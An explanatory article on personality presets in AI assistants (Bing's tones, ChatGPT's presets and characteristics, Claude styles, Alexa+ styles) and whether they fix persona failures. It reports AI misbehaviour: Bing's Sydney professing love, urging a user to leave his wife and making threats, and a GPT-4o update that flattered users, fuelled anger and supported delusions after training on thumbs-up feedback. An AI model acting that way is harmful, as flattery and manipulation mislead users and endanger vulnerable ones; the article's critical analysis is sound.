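# Selectable personality presets in AI assistants as a response to persona failures

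## From one built-in personality to a menu of tones

A personality preset is a ready-made tone or character that an AI assistant's developer writes and a user selects from a menu. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have all offered such menus since 2023, with labels like Precise, Friendly, Concise and Sassy. Microsoft and OpenAI introduced theirs after their assistants' single built-in personalities had failed publicly, which raises the question of whether a menu repairs a faulty personality or makes the result the user's choice.

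### Personas, defaults and presets

An assistant's persona is the consistent character, tone and manner it shows in conversation. The default persona is the one a user gets without choosing. The language model that generates an assistant's text can imitate many voices, so the developer has to choose one and keep the model to it through training and written instructions.

OpenAI uses "personality" to mean the style and tone of ChatGPT's replies, and tells users that changing it doesn't affect the assistant's abilities or safety rules. Someone who picks the Friendly preset and asks for computer code or a résumé should still get text that fits the request, without Friendly's chattiness.

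Within those limits, a preset can still change an answer considerably, judging by the samples OpenAI publishes. In one, a user is worried because someone read their message an hour ago and hasn't replied. The Professional answer is "yes, you're probably overthinking it", while the Efficient answer is "Without more data you cannot conclude anything." These answers differ in judgement as well as tone. A few samples can't prove much, but they are a reason not to assume that a preset can change style without changing substance.

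Users can also shape an assistant through custom instructions and memory. Custom instructions are free text that the user writes and the assistant receives with each conversation. Memory carries over facts and preferences from earlier conversations. With a preset, the developer writes the words and the user only picks the label. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, draws a similar line between instructions, which give context and guidance, and styles, which govern how Claude formats and delivers its replies. In practice these layers mix, and OpenAI warns that a saved memory can override or weaken a preset. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, advises readers who want blunter answers to delete any old instruction like "be encouraging". The resulting persona may therefore be a mix of preset, instructions and memories that nobody wrote as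 a whole.

Companion characters are a separate category because they have a name and usually a face or a voice. One example is Mico, an animated figure that reacts during voice conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*, Mico is leaving ordinary voice conversations and will continue as a tutor.

Some presets do not fit well into a definition based on tone. Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, has a built-in style called Proactive, in which Claude starts work immediately and makes routine decisions without asking. Users select it from the same list as Concise, but it changes what the assistant does as well as how it sounds.

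### Sydney and the flattering update

A persona failure is conduct so far from the intended persona that the developer has to repair, restrict or withdraw it.

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a small group of testers a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) described a two-hour exchange in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, repeatedly declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose had asked it to describe its "shadow self" and admitted to pushing it out of its comfort zone, but he had not asked for the declarations of love and could not steer the conversation away from them. When he asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave him sensible advice, then returned to the subject of love. Other testers reported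 arguments and threats. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, Microsoft blamed sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model, and the model's tendency to reflect the user's tone. Soon afterwards, in another post with the same heading, the company capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply.

ChatGPT's failure was less lurid but reached far more people. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in an assistant with 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and VentureBeat (2025) described reports of it supporting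 outright delusions. OpenAI's tests before launch had looked good, and the few users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the developer's instructions that a model reads before the user's message. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised users a choice of "multiple default personalities".

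In both cases the developer responded to the misconduct before introducing a menu. Bing's tones arrived about two weeks after Roose's column, when the cap on turns was already in force. ChatGPT's presets arrived more than three months after the rollback. So the menus were not the immediate fix. They could still make the next failure less likely, but that needs separate evidence.

### The menus, in order

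- March 2023: Microsoft adds three tones to Bing Chat: Precise for short, search-like answers, Creative for longer and more descriptive ones, and Balanced in between.
- November 2024: Anthropic gives Claude three preset styles, Formal, Concise and Explanatory, as Weatherbed (2024) reported.
- 7 August 2025: OpenAI adds Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd to ChatGPT, in the announcement *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025).
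- 23 October 2025: Microsoft adds Real Talk, a Copilot style that challenges the user's assumptions, for signed-in adults in the United States.
- 12 November 2025: with OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), ChatGPT's menu grows to eight: Default, Professional, Friendly (formerly Listener), Candid, Quirky, Efficient (formerly Robot), Nerdy and Cynical.
- 19 December 2025: ChatGPT gains "characteristics", separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, each with the choices more, less or default, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.
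- February 2026: Amazon launches Brief, Chill and Sweet for its voice assistant Alexa+, the styles that Çıtak (2026), in *Amazon launches new Alexa+ AI personality styles*, named; Amazon now lists a fourth, Sassy.

Users who rely on a preset for a steady tone depend on the developer to keep offering it, and developers have been quick to change their minds. In October 2026 ChatGPT's menu held Default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. It no longer included Nerdy, a preset whose traits had spread to the default model. Microsoft extended Copilot's Real Talk from the United States to the rest of the world, as Windows Report's *Copilot Real Talk Goes Global as Microsoft Pushes More Human-Like AI* recorded, but shut it down by early March 2026, telling Windows Latest (2026) that it had always been an experiment. Anthropic is also dismantling Claude's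 styles menu. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, Formal, Concise and Explanatory disappear, and users' custom styles become "skills", which a user switches on and then calls up by typing a command. Claude Code keeps its own list of styles.

The menus also differ in what they adjust. Bing's three tones mostly set how long an answer was and how closely it stuck to search, not the temperament that had alarmed Roose. When Microsoft announced them, it also separately changed the chat behaviour that had made replies seem "defensive or adversarial", which addressed the Sydney problem more directly. The company was also unsure how many tones it wanted. In the week of the launch, Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) quoted the head of the Bing division asking users whether there should be two or three.

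Amazon gives its styles more character, building each one from five dimensions (expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humour). The Sassy style uses sarcasm and occasional censored profanity. Users must pass additional security checks to turn it on, and it is unavailable when Amazon's children's mode is active. Microsoft similarly limited Real Talk to adults.

### What people mean by an unstable personality

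Complaints about an assistant's personality cover several largely unrelated problems, and a menu of tones might help with one but not another.

The Sydney episode was mainly a case of drift, a change of persona during one conversation. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on responsible AI, describes "conversational drift" in very long sessions, where replies became repetitive, unhelpful or inconsistent with the intended tone. The remedy it gives is a limit on the number of turns. A preset might counter drift if its instructions keep returning the model to a set tone. It might equally have no effect if an hour of strange conversation outweighs a few lines of instructions at the start.

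A release shift is a change in persona caused by the developer installing a new model or update, rather than by anything in the conversation. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, all aimed at personality and helpfulness, so a user who never opened the settings could get a somewhat different assistant every few months. These shifts have continued since the menus were introduced. Engadget reported that some users complained about ChatGPT's tone after the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. When OpenAI replaced the default model again in May 2026, promising more personalised answers and fewer gratuitous emoji, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that even subtle changes of tone can bring a backlash.

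Presets could help keep a chosen tone consistent when the underlying model changes, because OpenAI applies the user's selection across all its ChatGPT models. But OpenAI can also change the presets themselves. In November 2025 it rewrote Listener and Robot when it renamed them, so people who had chosen either one still saw their assistant's personality change with a release.

Spillover occurs when a trait that developers trained for one setting appears in others. The known case at OpenAI is the Nerdy preset. Spillover is the only listed problem that a menu can create, since an assistant with a single persona has no second persona for traits to spread from.

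An assistant's persona can be consistent and still be bad for users, as when it is sycophantic. The GPT-4o update was a release shift that delivered a sycophantic model. Had OpenAI left it in place, the shift would have been over within two days, and ChatGPT would then have been consistently sycophantic. Making a persona more consistent doesn't fix a trait like this. A menu might let users avoid flattery by choosing a blunter preset, or it might let those who enjoy flattery choose more of it. OpenAI reported that its first four presets met or exceeded its internal standard for reducing sycophancy, but gave no figures for them. Amazon markets Sweet as the customer's "biggest cheerleader". Such warmth need not involve dishonesty, and experiments can test whether it reduces accuracy.

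A mismatch of taste differs from all of these because nothing has failed. Komando dislikes the compliments that open the default ChatGPT personality's feedback on her plans, so she recommends Candid with every characteristic set to less. She adds that the settings change the tone but not the accuracy. OpenAI gave such differences in taste as a reason for the November 2025 menu, saying that preferences vary between people and even between one person's conversations. A menu is the right tool for that. However, OpenAI's first response to the April 2025 episode moved from a harmful trait to varied preferences within a few paragraphs, as though the second explained the first, when a model that encourages delusions is defective whatever tone its users prefer.

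### Four ways to be responsible

"Responsibility" is equally ambiguous. It can mean having caused an outcome, having the task of preventing it, deserving blame for it, or being legally liable for it. The April 2025 failure shows how much these meanings can differ.

OpenAI had added a reward signal (a score given to a model's answers in training, which makes highly scored behaviour more frequent) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it concluded that these clicks had probably amplified the flattery. It would be odd to blame users for this, since they had no way to know what effect their clicks would have. Noticing the problem was OpenAI's job, and the company accepted this, writing that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Roose played a larger and more deliberate part in his own conversation, but it was still Microsoft that could shorten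 the sessions or change the model.

Legal liability is different from blame, since a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it did nothing blameworthy, and bad behavior does not always create liability.

A user who selects Cynical might get a hurtful reply at a bad moment. Their choice would be part of the cause, since the default would probably have answered more gently. Whether they deserve any blame depends on what the menu led them to expect, and OpenAI describes the preset as irreverent but not hostile. It isn't obvious that choosing the preset also makes them responsible for keeping it from being hostile, since they neither wrote nor tested it. The suspicion that menus shift responsibility to users therefore combines separate claims about cause, blame, and duty, and some could be true while others are false.

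### What each answer predicts

If presets fix persona failures, a model should hold its tone better over a long conversation with a preset than without one. Users who have chosen a tone should notice less change when a new model arrives. Traits trained for one preset should not appear in others, and harmful traits such as sycophancy should become rarer, even in the warmest preset. Across the industry, developers should need fewer rollbacks and emergency restrictions.

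If the menus mainly shift responsibility to users, failures would continue at about the old rate, and developers would still be the only people able to fix them. Companies would answer complaints about harm by pointing to the settings. Observers might blame a user more for a bad answer if the user had selected the tone, even when that choice had no effect on the error. The number of people who open the menu also matters. If most never do, they still get the default persona, and a company that offers the menu as its answer to a bad default has not fixed the problem for them.

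Both predictions could be true. A preset could keep an assistant's manner steady for months and also give its developer a convenient defense when that manner does harm. It is also possible that neither is true, and that presets satisfy users' tastes without much effect on failures or on who is held responsible for them.

The timing of the launches makes the first answer hard to test from the public record. OpenAI announced its four presets together with a model it had trained specifically to flatter less. On prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent. Microsoft launched Bing's tones while it was strictly capping the length of chats. Fewer reported problems after either launch could be due entirely to the training or the cap. Only a comparison that varies the preset and holds the model fixed can isolate the effect of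 the presets.

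## How a personality preset works

A developer can make a Friendly preset behave differently from Default by adding text to the system prompt, sending the request to a differently trained model, or rewarding the model in training for performing the persona well. Microsoft combined prompts with separate models for Bing, and OpenAI has combined a prompt with a training reward. The method determines how much of the assistant's behaviour a preset can change and whether it also affects users who never selected it.

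### Text in the system prompt

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on all the text it has received and written so far, and the software picks one. The system prompt is part of that text, so an instruction to be warm and a little funny makes warm and funny wording more likely. Selecting a different preset doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

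For companies that build their own assistants, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* includes two sample personality instructions, each a few short paragraphs long. One describes a steady, direct collaborator who assumes the user is competent and avoids emojis and profanity unless the user has established that style. The other describes a curious, sometimes playful assistant that offers a point of view instead of mirroring the user. OpenAI distinguishes personality, meaning how the assistant sounds, from "collaboration style", meaning how it works, such as when it asks questions or how much it assumes. The first sample mixes the two, since the text under its "Personality" heading includes an instruction to proceed with a reasonably clear request instead of stopping to ask for clarification. It is probably hard to describe a character without also describing some of its behavior.

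A prompt is attractive because the developer can quickly change it and quickly reverse the change. In January 2026 OpenAI made ChatGPT's default persona more conversational through a change listed in its *Model Release Notes* as a "Personality System Prompt Update". OpenAI made other changes of tone by updating the model, including one in March that cut teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…".

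A prompt works only as well as the model follows it. In an example OpenAI gave when it launched GPT-5.1, a user told the assistant to always reply in six words, then asked where to travel in the summer. GPT-5 suggested Japan in six words but continued for several more sentences, while GPT-5.1 stopped after six words. The instruction was identical, so the difference came from the model. A preset's text depends on the model in the same way. A prompt also can't give a model a skill it lacks. Telling a model to write like a tax lawyer changes its style but doesn't add to its knowledge of tax law.

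### A different model behind each mode

Switching between Bing's three modes changed the model as well as the initial prompt, according to Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at Microsoft (Edwards, 2023, *AI-powered Bing Chat gains three distinct personalities*, Ars Technica). The models had received additional training from human responses to their output. Members of the Bing team said the modes involved more than a change in "temperature", a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable words.

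Edwards tried all three presets. Creative gave short, eccentric suggestions that were not always safe or practical, whereas Precise sometimes suggested nothing if it found no safe way to do what the user wanted. In this informal trial, then, the presets differed in caution as well as style. Balanced often wrote the longest answers, despite its label.

Two weeks later, Parakhin described the modes by purpose, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *How Bing Thinks About The Bing Chat Modes* (2023). Balanced was for common tasks at maximum speed, Creative for longer and slower writing, and Precise for the fewest conjectures. Bing's on-screen descriptions called Balanced "reasonable and coherent" and did not mention speed for any mode, so a user who wanted a moderate tone was also choosing the fast option without knowing it.

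By August 2023, Creative and Precise ran entirely on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, while Balanced used a combination of models that included GPT-4, according to a post by Parakhin cited in The Decoder's *Bing Chat offers 100% GPT-4 in creative and precision modes*. Creative and Precise may still have used versions of GPT-4 with different additional training, which would fit what Parakhin had said in March.

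Routing can change anything that differs between two models, including knowledge, reasoning, speed and which requests they refuse. That makes it the most powerful of the three methods and the hardest to describe honestly as a choice of tone. It also costs more, since the developer has to maintain and test every model the presets use.

ChatGPT's menu works differently, because OpenAI applies each preset across all its models. The model can still vary with the user's plan and the subject of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026, the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans use GPT-6 Sol, the Free and Go plans use GPT-6 Luna, and GPT-6 Astra is reserved for the Pro reasoning option. Two people who both choose Candid may therefore be talking to different models. In October 2025 OpenAI also began sending parts of conversations that showed signs of acute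 distress to an updated GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic routing or another model without extended reasoning.

### Rewarding the persona in training

The remaining method changes the model's weights. OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), describes two stages of post-training, which follows a model's initial large-scale training. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts and reward signals determine how its weights change.

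To train a preset this way, a developer puts the preset's instructions in front of the training prompts and adds a reward for staying in character. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) confirms that the company did this for Nerdy, which had a system prompt and its own reward signal. The method suits qualities that are easier to recognise than to describe. Many people who couldn't write instructions for comic timing could still pick the funnier of two answers, and training can use thousands of such judgements.

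Any flaws in the judgements behind the reward affect what the model learns, however. If the scorer gives higher marks to answers that use a particular phrase, the model learns to use that phrase. The habit can also spread beyond the preset because every preset shares the same weights, and OpenAI concedes that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a habit will stay within the condition where it was rewarded. Undoing the change takes more training or a return to an older model.

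### Why an instruction can't remove a learned trait

A prompt changes the model's input but not its weights, where traits learned in training are stored. An instruction such as "do not flatter the user" therefore counteracts the tendency to flatter without removing it. As a hypothetical example, if a model opens 40 per cent of its replies with unearned praise and the instruction cuts the odds of this twentyfold, the rate falls to about 3 per cent. One user might hardly notice the remaining flattery, but an assistant with hundreds of millions of users would still produce a great many such replies. The rate may also rise again when other text in the conversation works against the instruction, for example when the user seeks compliments.

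OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress a verbal habit in GPT-5.5, then published a command that let users remove the instruction and restore the habit. In April 2025, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt on a Sunday but still began replacing the flattering model the next day.

A more basic limit is that someone has to notice a trait before anyone can write an instruction against it. OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update without recognising what was wrong with it, so presets written beforehand would not have been designed to counter the flattery. A blunt preset might have reduced the flattery by luck for users who had selected it.

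### Which layer wins in ChatGPT

A ChatGPT reply may reflect a preset, four characteristics, custom instructions, saved memories and the request itself, and these can contradict one another. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document that sets out how the company's models should behave, deals with conflicts by giving every instruction a rank:

- Root rules are fixed, and nobody can override them in a conversation. They include the bans on helping with catastrophic or violent harm.
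- System rules come from OpenAI and may vary with the product or the user's age.
- Developer instructions come from companies that build on OpenAI's models.
- User instructions come from the person in the conversation.
- Guidelines are defaults that give way even to a hint. A user who asks for a realistic pirate doesn't also have to ask for swearing.

A higher-ranked instruction overrides a lower-ranked one, and within a rank a later instruction overrides an earlier one. Tone and style are guidelines. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults one rank higher, which only an explicit instruction can change. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". OpenAI also commits to never letting customisation in ChatGPT override anything above the guideline rank. Under these rules, a preset may make ChatGPT sarcastic or brief,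 but not less truthful.

In practice, OpenAI treats presets as defaults and tells users that instructions during a conversation can "adjust or obscure" them. But OpenAI writes the preset text and, at least for Nerdy, delivered it in a system prompt, which outranks anything the user types. Applied literally, that ranking would put Cynical's sarcasm above a user's request to stop.

When instructions about style conflict, the order of priority roughly starts with OpenAI's fixed rules. The user's request comes next, including the conventions of the requested format, so a cover letter reads like a cover letter under any preset. Saved memories come third, since they can override the preset. Custom instructions probably rank with memories because they are also the user's own words, although OpenAI says only that a preset works alongside them. The preset outranks only the standard style.

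It is harder to tell where characteristics rank in this order. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* also describes them as working "alongside" the preset, so a user who picks Friendly and sets warmth to "less" can't know from this what to expect. The order doesn't guarantee a result either. OpenAI says a memory "may" override a preset, and the result can vary because the model has to reconcile the instructions each time it writes.

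Suppose a user has selected Cynical, has a saved memory asking for professional answers, and requests a condolence note for a colleague. The request determines the tone of the note, and the memory should mute the sarcasm in the assistant's comments around it. So little of Cynical may remain that the user could reasonably conclude the preset had stopped working.

Before November 2025, changing a preset or custom instructions affected only new conversations. Since then, it has also affected existing ones. OpenAI presented this as a way to keep the experience consistent, and it does make a user's chats more consistent with each other. But it can make a single chat less consistent, because the tone may change from one reply to the next while earlier replies in the old tone remain in the model's context. The model can also change mid-conversation. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing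 chats continued automatically on its successors.

Users can also change their style preferences without opening the menu. The same November release allowed ChatGPT to offer to update these preferences when a user kept asking for a certain tone. If the user accepts, a request made in one conversation can then apply to all of the user's conversations.

### One worried message under three presets

Professional and Efficient gave very different replies to the worried message about an unanswered text. OpenAI also gives sample replies for Default and Friendly. The user writes, "They read my message an hour ago. Am I overthinking this?" The Default, Friendly and Efficient replies compare as follows.

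| Preset | Short extract | Is the user overthinking? | What does the silence mean? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | "It's totally normal to start spiraling a bit" | No direct answer | People fill it with theories, usually unhelpful ones | None |
| Friendly | "Probably. But that's not a moral failing" | Probably yes | The other person may simply be busy | Put it aside for now |
| Efficient | "You are assuming intent from silence." | Implies yes | Nothing can be concluded yet | None |

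The Default reply is sympathetic and uses the phrase "our brains", as if the assistant shared the problem. The Friendly reply is just as kind but chattier, and compares the worry to a loose tooth that the mind keeps poking. The Efficient reply offers no comfort, and its first sentence could sound like a reprimand to someone who is already anxious.

The replies also differ in substance. The Friendly reply suggests a harmless explanation and says that an hour is too short to count as being ignored. The Efficient reply agrees that an hour is not unusual but doesn't favour any explanation, which is more careful but possibly less useful at that moment. Only the Friendly reply gives the user something to do. The Default reply assumes that the user is spiralling, which the user didn't quite say.

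OpenAI chose its samples to make the presets look distinct. Some of the Default samples end at a colon, so the Default reply here may be the start of a longer answer that contained advice. A model also words its replies differently each time, even with the same settings.

Still, the other samples follow a sensible pattern. All seven personas say yes when asked whether ants farm fungi. When asked for quick advice before a big presentation, Default recommends a slow breath and eye contact, while Efficient recommends choosing one core message and repeating it in the opening, body and closing. The preset changes only the style when a question has a settled answer, but it seems to influence the substance when the answer depends on judgement, so a persona matters most for questions of judgement.

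OpenAI's own descriptions also suggest that choosing a preset for its manner affects what the assistant includes, such as warnings or citations. Candid should call out risks and gaps. Friendly should bring up trade-offs and may ask a clarifying question. Efficient should sometimes cite sources for factual claims.

### "The same abilities and safety rules"

OpenAI tells users that a preset does not change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows, and it says much the same of characteristics. The claim about rules is true by design if it means that the written rules are identical under every preset, since the *Model Spec* has no separate chapter for a preset such as Cynical. It could also mean that the model obeys those rules equally well under every preset, which only testing can establish. Presets add to the situations that training has to cover, and OpenAI acknowledges that its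 models do not yet fully match the *Model Spec*, partly because training can teach unintended behaviour and can't cover every situation.

On the second reading, the claim makes predictions that an outsider could check by comparing presets on a single model:

- The model should answer equally many factual, mathematical and coding questions correctly under Efficient, Quirky and Default.
- It should refuse the same dangerous requests under every preset, and no more of the harmless ones.
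- A message that suggests a crisis should bring equally prompt and serious help under Cynical as under Friendly.
- The model should accept a user's false statement no more often under Friendly than under Efficient.
- Readers who see only the code or résumé that ChatGPT produced should be unable to guess the preset.

Some of these may fail, at least slightly. The Efficient preset puts the direct answer first and the reasoning after it. A language model writes in order, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't help produce it. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidance told models to show their work before answering hard calculations. Models that reason in a hidden message first can avoid this problem, so the same preset could reduce accuracy on some models but not others.

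More warmth may also make answers less complete. OpenAI specifies that answers should keep the same length and completeness on the "less" setting of warmth and of enthusiasm, but it doesn't specify this for "more". In its examples of job interview tips, the less warm answer recommends researching the company and confirming logistics, and the warmer answer leaves both out. These examples are only a sentence or two long, so they don't establish what typical replies include.

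Finding no difference would not be enough to confirm OpenAI's claim, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of 1,000 questions right under Default, and the tester then asks it a different 1,000 under Friendly. Chance alone could separate the two scores by about 2.6 percentage points, so the test could not reliably detect a loss of one point. Asking the same questions under both presets makes the comparison more precise. The tester should also state beforehand how large a difference would count as a change in ability.

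*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a suite of tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the *Model Spec*. Running the suite once per preset and comparing the scores would directly test the claim about safety rules. The comparison would also have to include ChatGPT's routing, because a user in distress may get an answer from a different model than the one under test.

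### Every preset is another configuration to test

ChatGPT has seven base styles, counting Default, and four characteristics with three positions each, which gives 7 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 567 combinations. Across the three GPT-6 models in the chat product, there are 1,701, not counting memories or custom instructions. Another base style would add 243. In *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, TechRadar regretted that the characteristics weren't sliders, which would have allowed far more combinations.

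Developers don't have to test all of these equally. Emoji settings are unlikely to affect how a model handles a request for help with a weapon, and a developer can test each setting alone and then the combinations that look risky, such as Cynical with low warmth. Rare failures are harder to catch. A tester needs about 3,000 replies to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies, and testing every combination on one model this way takes 1.7 million replies. Software can generate and grade that many, but expert testers can't read them all, and expert testers were the ones who sensed that something was off in April 2025.

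A preset may also need revising when the underlying model changes. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* notes that GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely and directly than earlier models, and advises companies to revisit instructions like "be concise" when they switch to it. An instruction written to shorten a talkative model's answers may make a terse model curt. The Efficient preset, which is largely an instruction to be concise, could therefore become noticeably colder on a new model even if OpenAI left its wording unchanged.

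## What developers said when they added and withdrew presets

Every preset adds to a developer's testing, so OpenAI and Microsoft must have expected some benefit from offering them. Their announcements, essays and replies to customers are the main public evidence of what they expected. These statements show which purposes a company was willing to defend in public, and when. They can't prove that a preset did what its developer hoped, or that the stated purposes were the real motives, since companies also write to calm customers and limit legal risk. Omissions prove even less, because a company may leave out a reason that is embarrassing or that nobody asked about.

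### A plan older than the flattering update

OpenAI was already planning to let users customise ChatGPT two years before the flattering update. *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, which OpenAI published on 16 February 2023, appeared in the same month as the Sydney conversations but responded instead to users who had shared ChatGPT answers they considered politically biased or offensive. OpenAI proposed to improve the default, to let each user customise the assistant "up to limits defined by society", and to ask the public where the defaults and limits should lie.

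OpenAI argued for customisation largely on the grounds that making all these decisions alone, or building one "monolithic" system for everyone, would break its charter commitment to avoid concentrating power unduly. It accepted that customisation would give some users answers the company strongly disagreed with.

Tone presets give users much less control than OpenAI described in 2023, when it wrote of users defining their AI's values. Someone who picks Quirky or asks for fewer emoji doesn't change the values OpenAI set. The argument about a company's undue power is therefore much weaker for presets, since few people worry about a company controlling things like emoji use.

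OpenAI's 2023 essay also warned that customisation taken to the extreme would risk "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs", but in April 2025 the company offered more customisation in its response to sycophancy. The two positions are compatible, because a short menu of tones is far from the extreme the essay described. However, the earlier argument gives no grounds to expect that offering a choice would make an assistant flatter people less.

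### Two explanations of the flattering update

OpenAI published its first explanation of the GPT-4o failure in April, within days and while it was still investigating. Near the top of the post, it mentioned "more personalization features" alongside new fixes and a revised way of weighing feedback, as if all three were part of the repair. Further down, it listed its steps to realign the model, which were changes to training and system prompts, stronger guardrails for honesty, more user testing before launch, and broader evaluations. After that list, OpenAI said it "also" believed in giving more control to users who disagreed with the default. The full post can therefore be read as treating personalization either as part of the repair or as a separate measure, but a user who stopped after the second paragraph would have thought it was part of the repair.

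One of the promised controls fits poorly with OpenAI's statement in the same post that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The control would let users give feedback in real time and directly influence their conversations. This is less dangerous than using the same feedback in training, because one person's reactions would no longer change the model for everyone. Still, someone who rewards flattery would presumably get more of it.

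The post of 2 May dealt with how a faulty model had passed review. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet no test in the launch process tracked it. The company promised six changes:

- It would treat personality, like deception and reliability, as a possible reason to block a launch, even when user tests looked good.
- It might add an early testing phase that interested users could join.
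- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would improve its automated tests and its live trials with users.
- It would measure more closely whether models followed the *Model Spec*.
- It would announce updates more openly, including subtle ones.

None of these gives users a setting to change. The only personalisation feature the May post discusses is memory, which OpenAI had seen worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. The company also left none of the work of prevention to users. It accepted responsibility for interpreting their feedback, and wrote that it had to take more care because people increasingly used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

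Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, indicated that the company had not dropped the idea of presets after it understood what had gone wrong. TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with* quoted answers she gave on Reddit after the April post. She said her team had "been working on" both a set of presets and a default that everyone could tolerate, which she called "not feasible" but worth approaching. She thought that users would find ready-made descriptions easier to understand than "30 sliders on traits", and that they shouldn't have to invent a personality themselves.

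Jang's reason is ease of use. Her wording also suggests that work on presets began before the rollback, or at least didn't start as a repair for it. So the May post probably doesn't mention presets because they were irrelevant to its subject. OpenAI had one project to stop shipping sycophantic models and another to offer more tones, and it announced them together in April.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, it credited the fall in sycophancy to new evaluations and to training on examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much. It introduced the four presets under a separate heading, as a "research preview", and said that better steerability had made them possible. Its statement that all four met its internal bar on sycophancy is therefore best read as reporting a safety check, not as claiming that the presets helped to reduce sycophancy.

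OpenAI also admitted in that announcement that reducing sycophancy sometimes reduces user satisfaction. That gives the company a commercial interest in finding a harmless way to make its assistant pleasant, and selectable warmth could be one.

OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's flattery on a combination of changes that included thumbs-up data, but Mikhail Parakhin, the former head of Bing, traced it to the introduction of memory, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves*. In his account, the developers originally planned to let users see and edit the profiles that the system had written about them. People reacted badly to remarks such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the developers hid the profiles, and Parakhin connected this to the training that produced "extreme sycophancy". He had worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, rather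 than on ChatGPT itself. Both explanations could be partly right, but outsiders cannot check either one.

### Altman's "real solution" and the end of GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 without warning, many users made the opposite complaint, that the new model was cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. NE Herald's *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 backlash, assures warmer tone* (2025) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded the company had "underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

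Altman concluded from this that OpenAI needed "more per-user customization of model personality". He said so in a post of 13 August, which TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* (2025) reproduced, and also promised a warmer GPT-5 that most users would find less annoying than GPT-4o. Two days later, in a post quoted in The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI to rollout a friendlier ChatGPT-5 personality with subtle phrases* (2025), he called letting users customise ChatGPT's style much more "the real solution here".

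Altman's "here" referred to the argument over warmth. He was commenting on an update that made GPT-5 use phrases like "Good question" and "Great start", which some users would welcome and others would find grating. Customisation is a sensible answer to that disagreement. He wasn't proposing it as a cure for a model that encourages delusions, though the sentence could be read that way on its own. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported that OpenAI found no increase in flattery in its internal tests after the update. "Good question" is already mild praise, so that result depends heavily on what the tests counted as flattery.

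Futurism's *To the Curb* was much harsher, taking the episode as a sign that OpenAI knew many of its users were hooked on sycophancy and was willing to give in to them. This goes beyond what Altman wrote, since he wanted the warmth without GPT-4o's faults. But his wording deserves criticism. In May, OpenAI had described sycophancy as a safety concern that could affect mental health and encourage risky behaviour. By August, its chief executive was calling GPT-4o "annoying (to most users)", which makes the fault sound like a matter of taste and no problem for the minority who weren't annoyed.

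The presets had been available for a week when Altman called for more customisation. They included a supportive one called Listener, but the people protesting still wanted GPT-4o. Some may not have known about the presets, but the others evidently did not see a new tone on a new model as a substitute for the persona they had lost.

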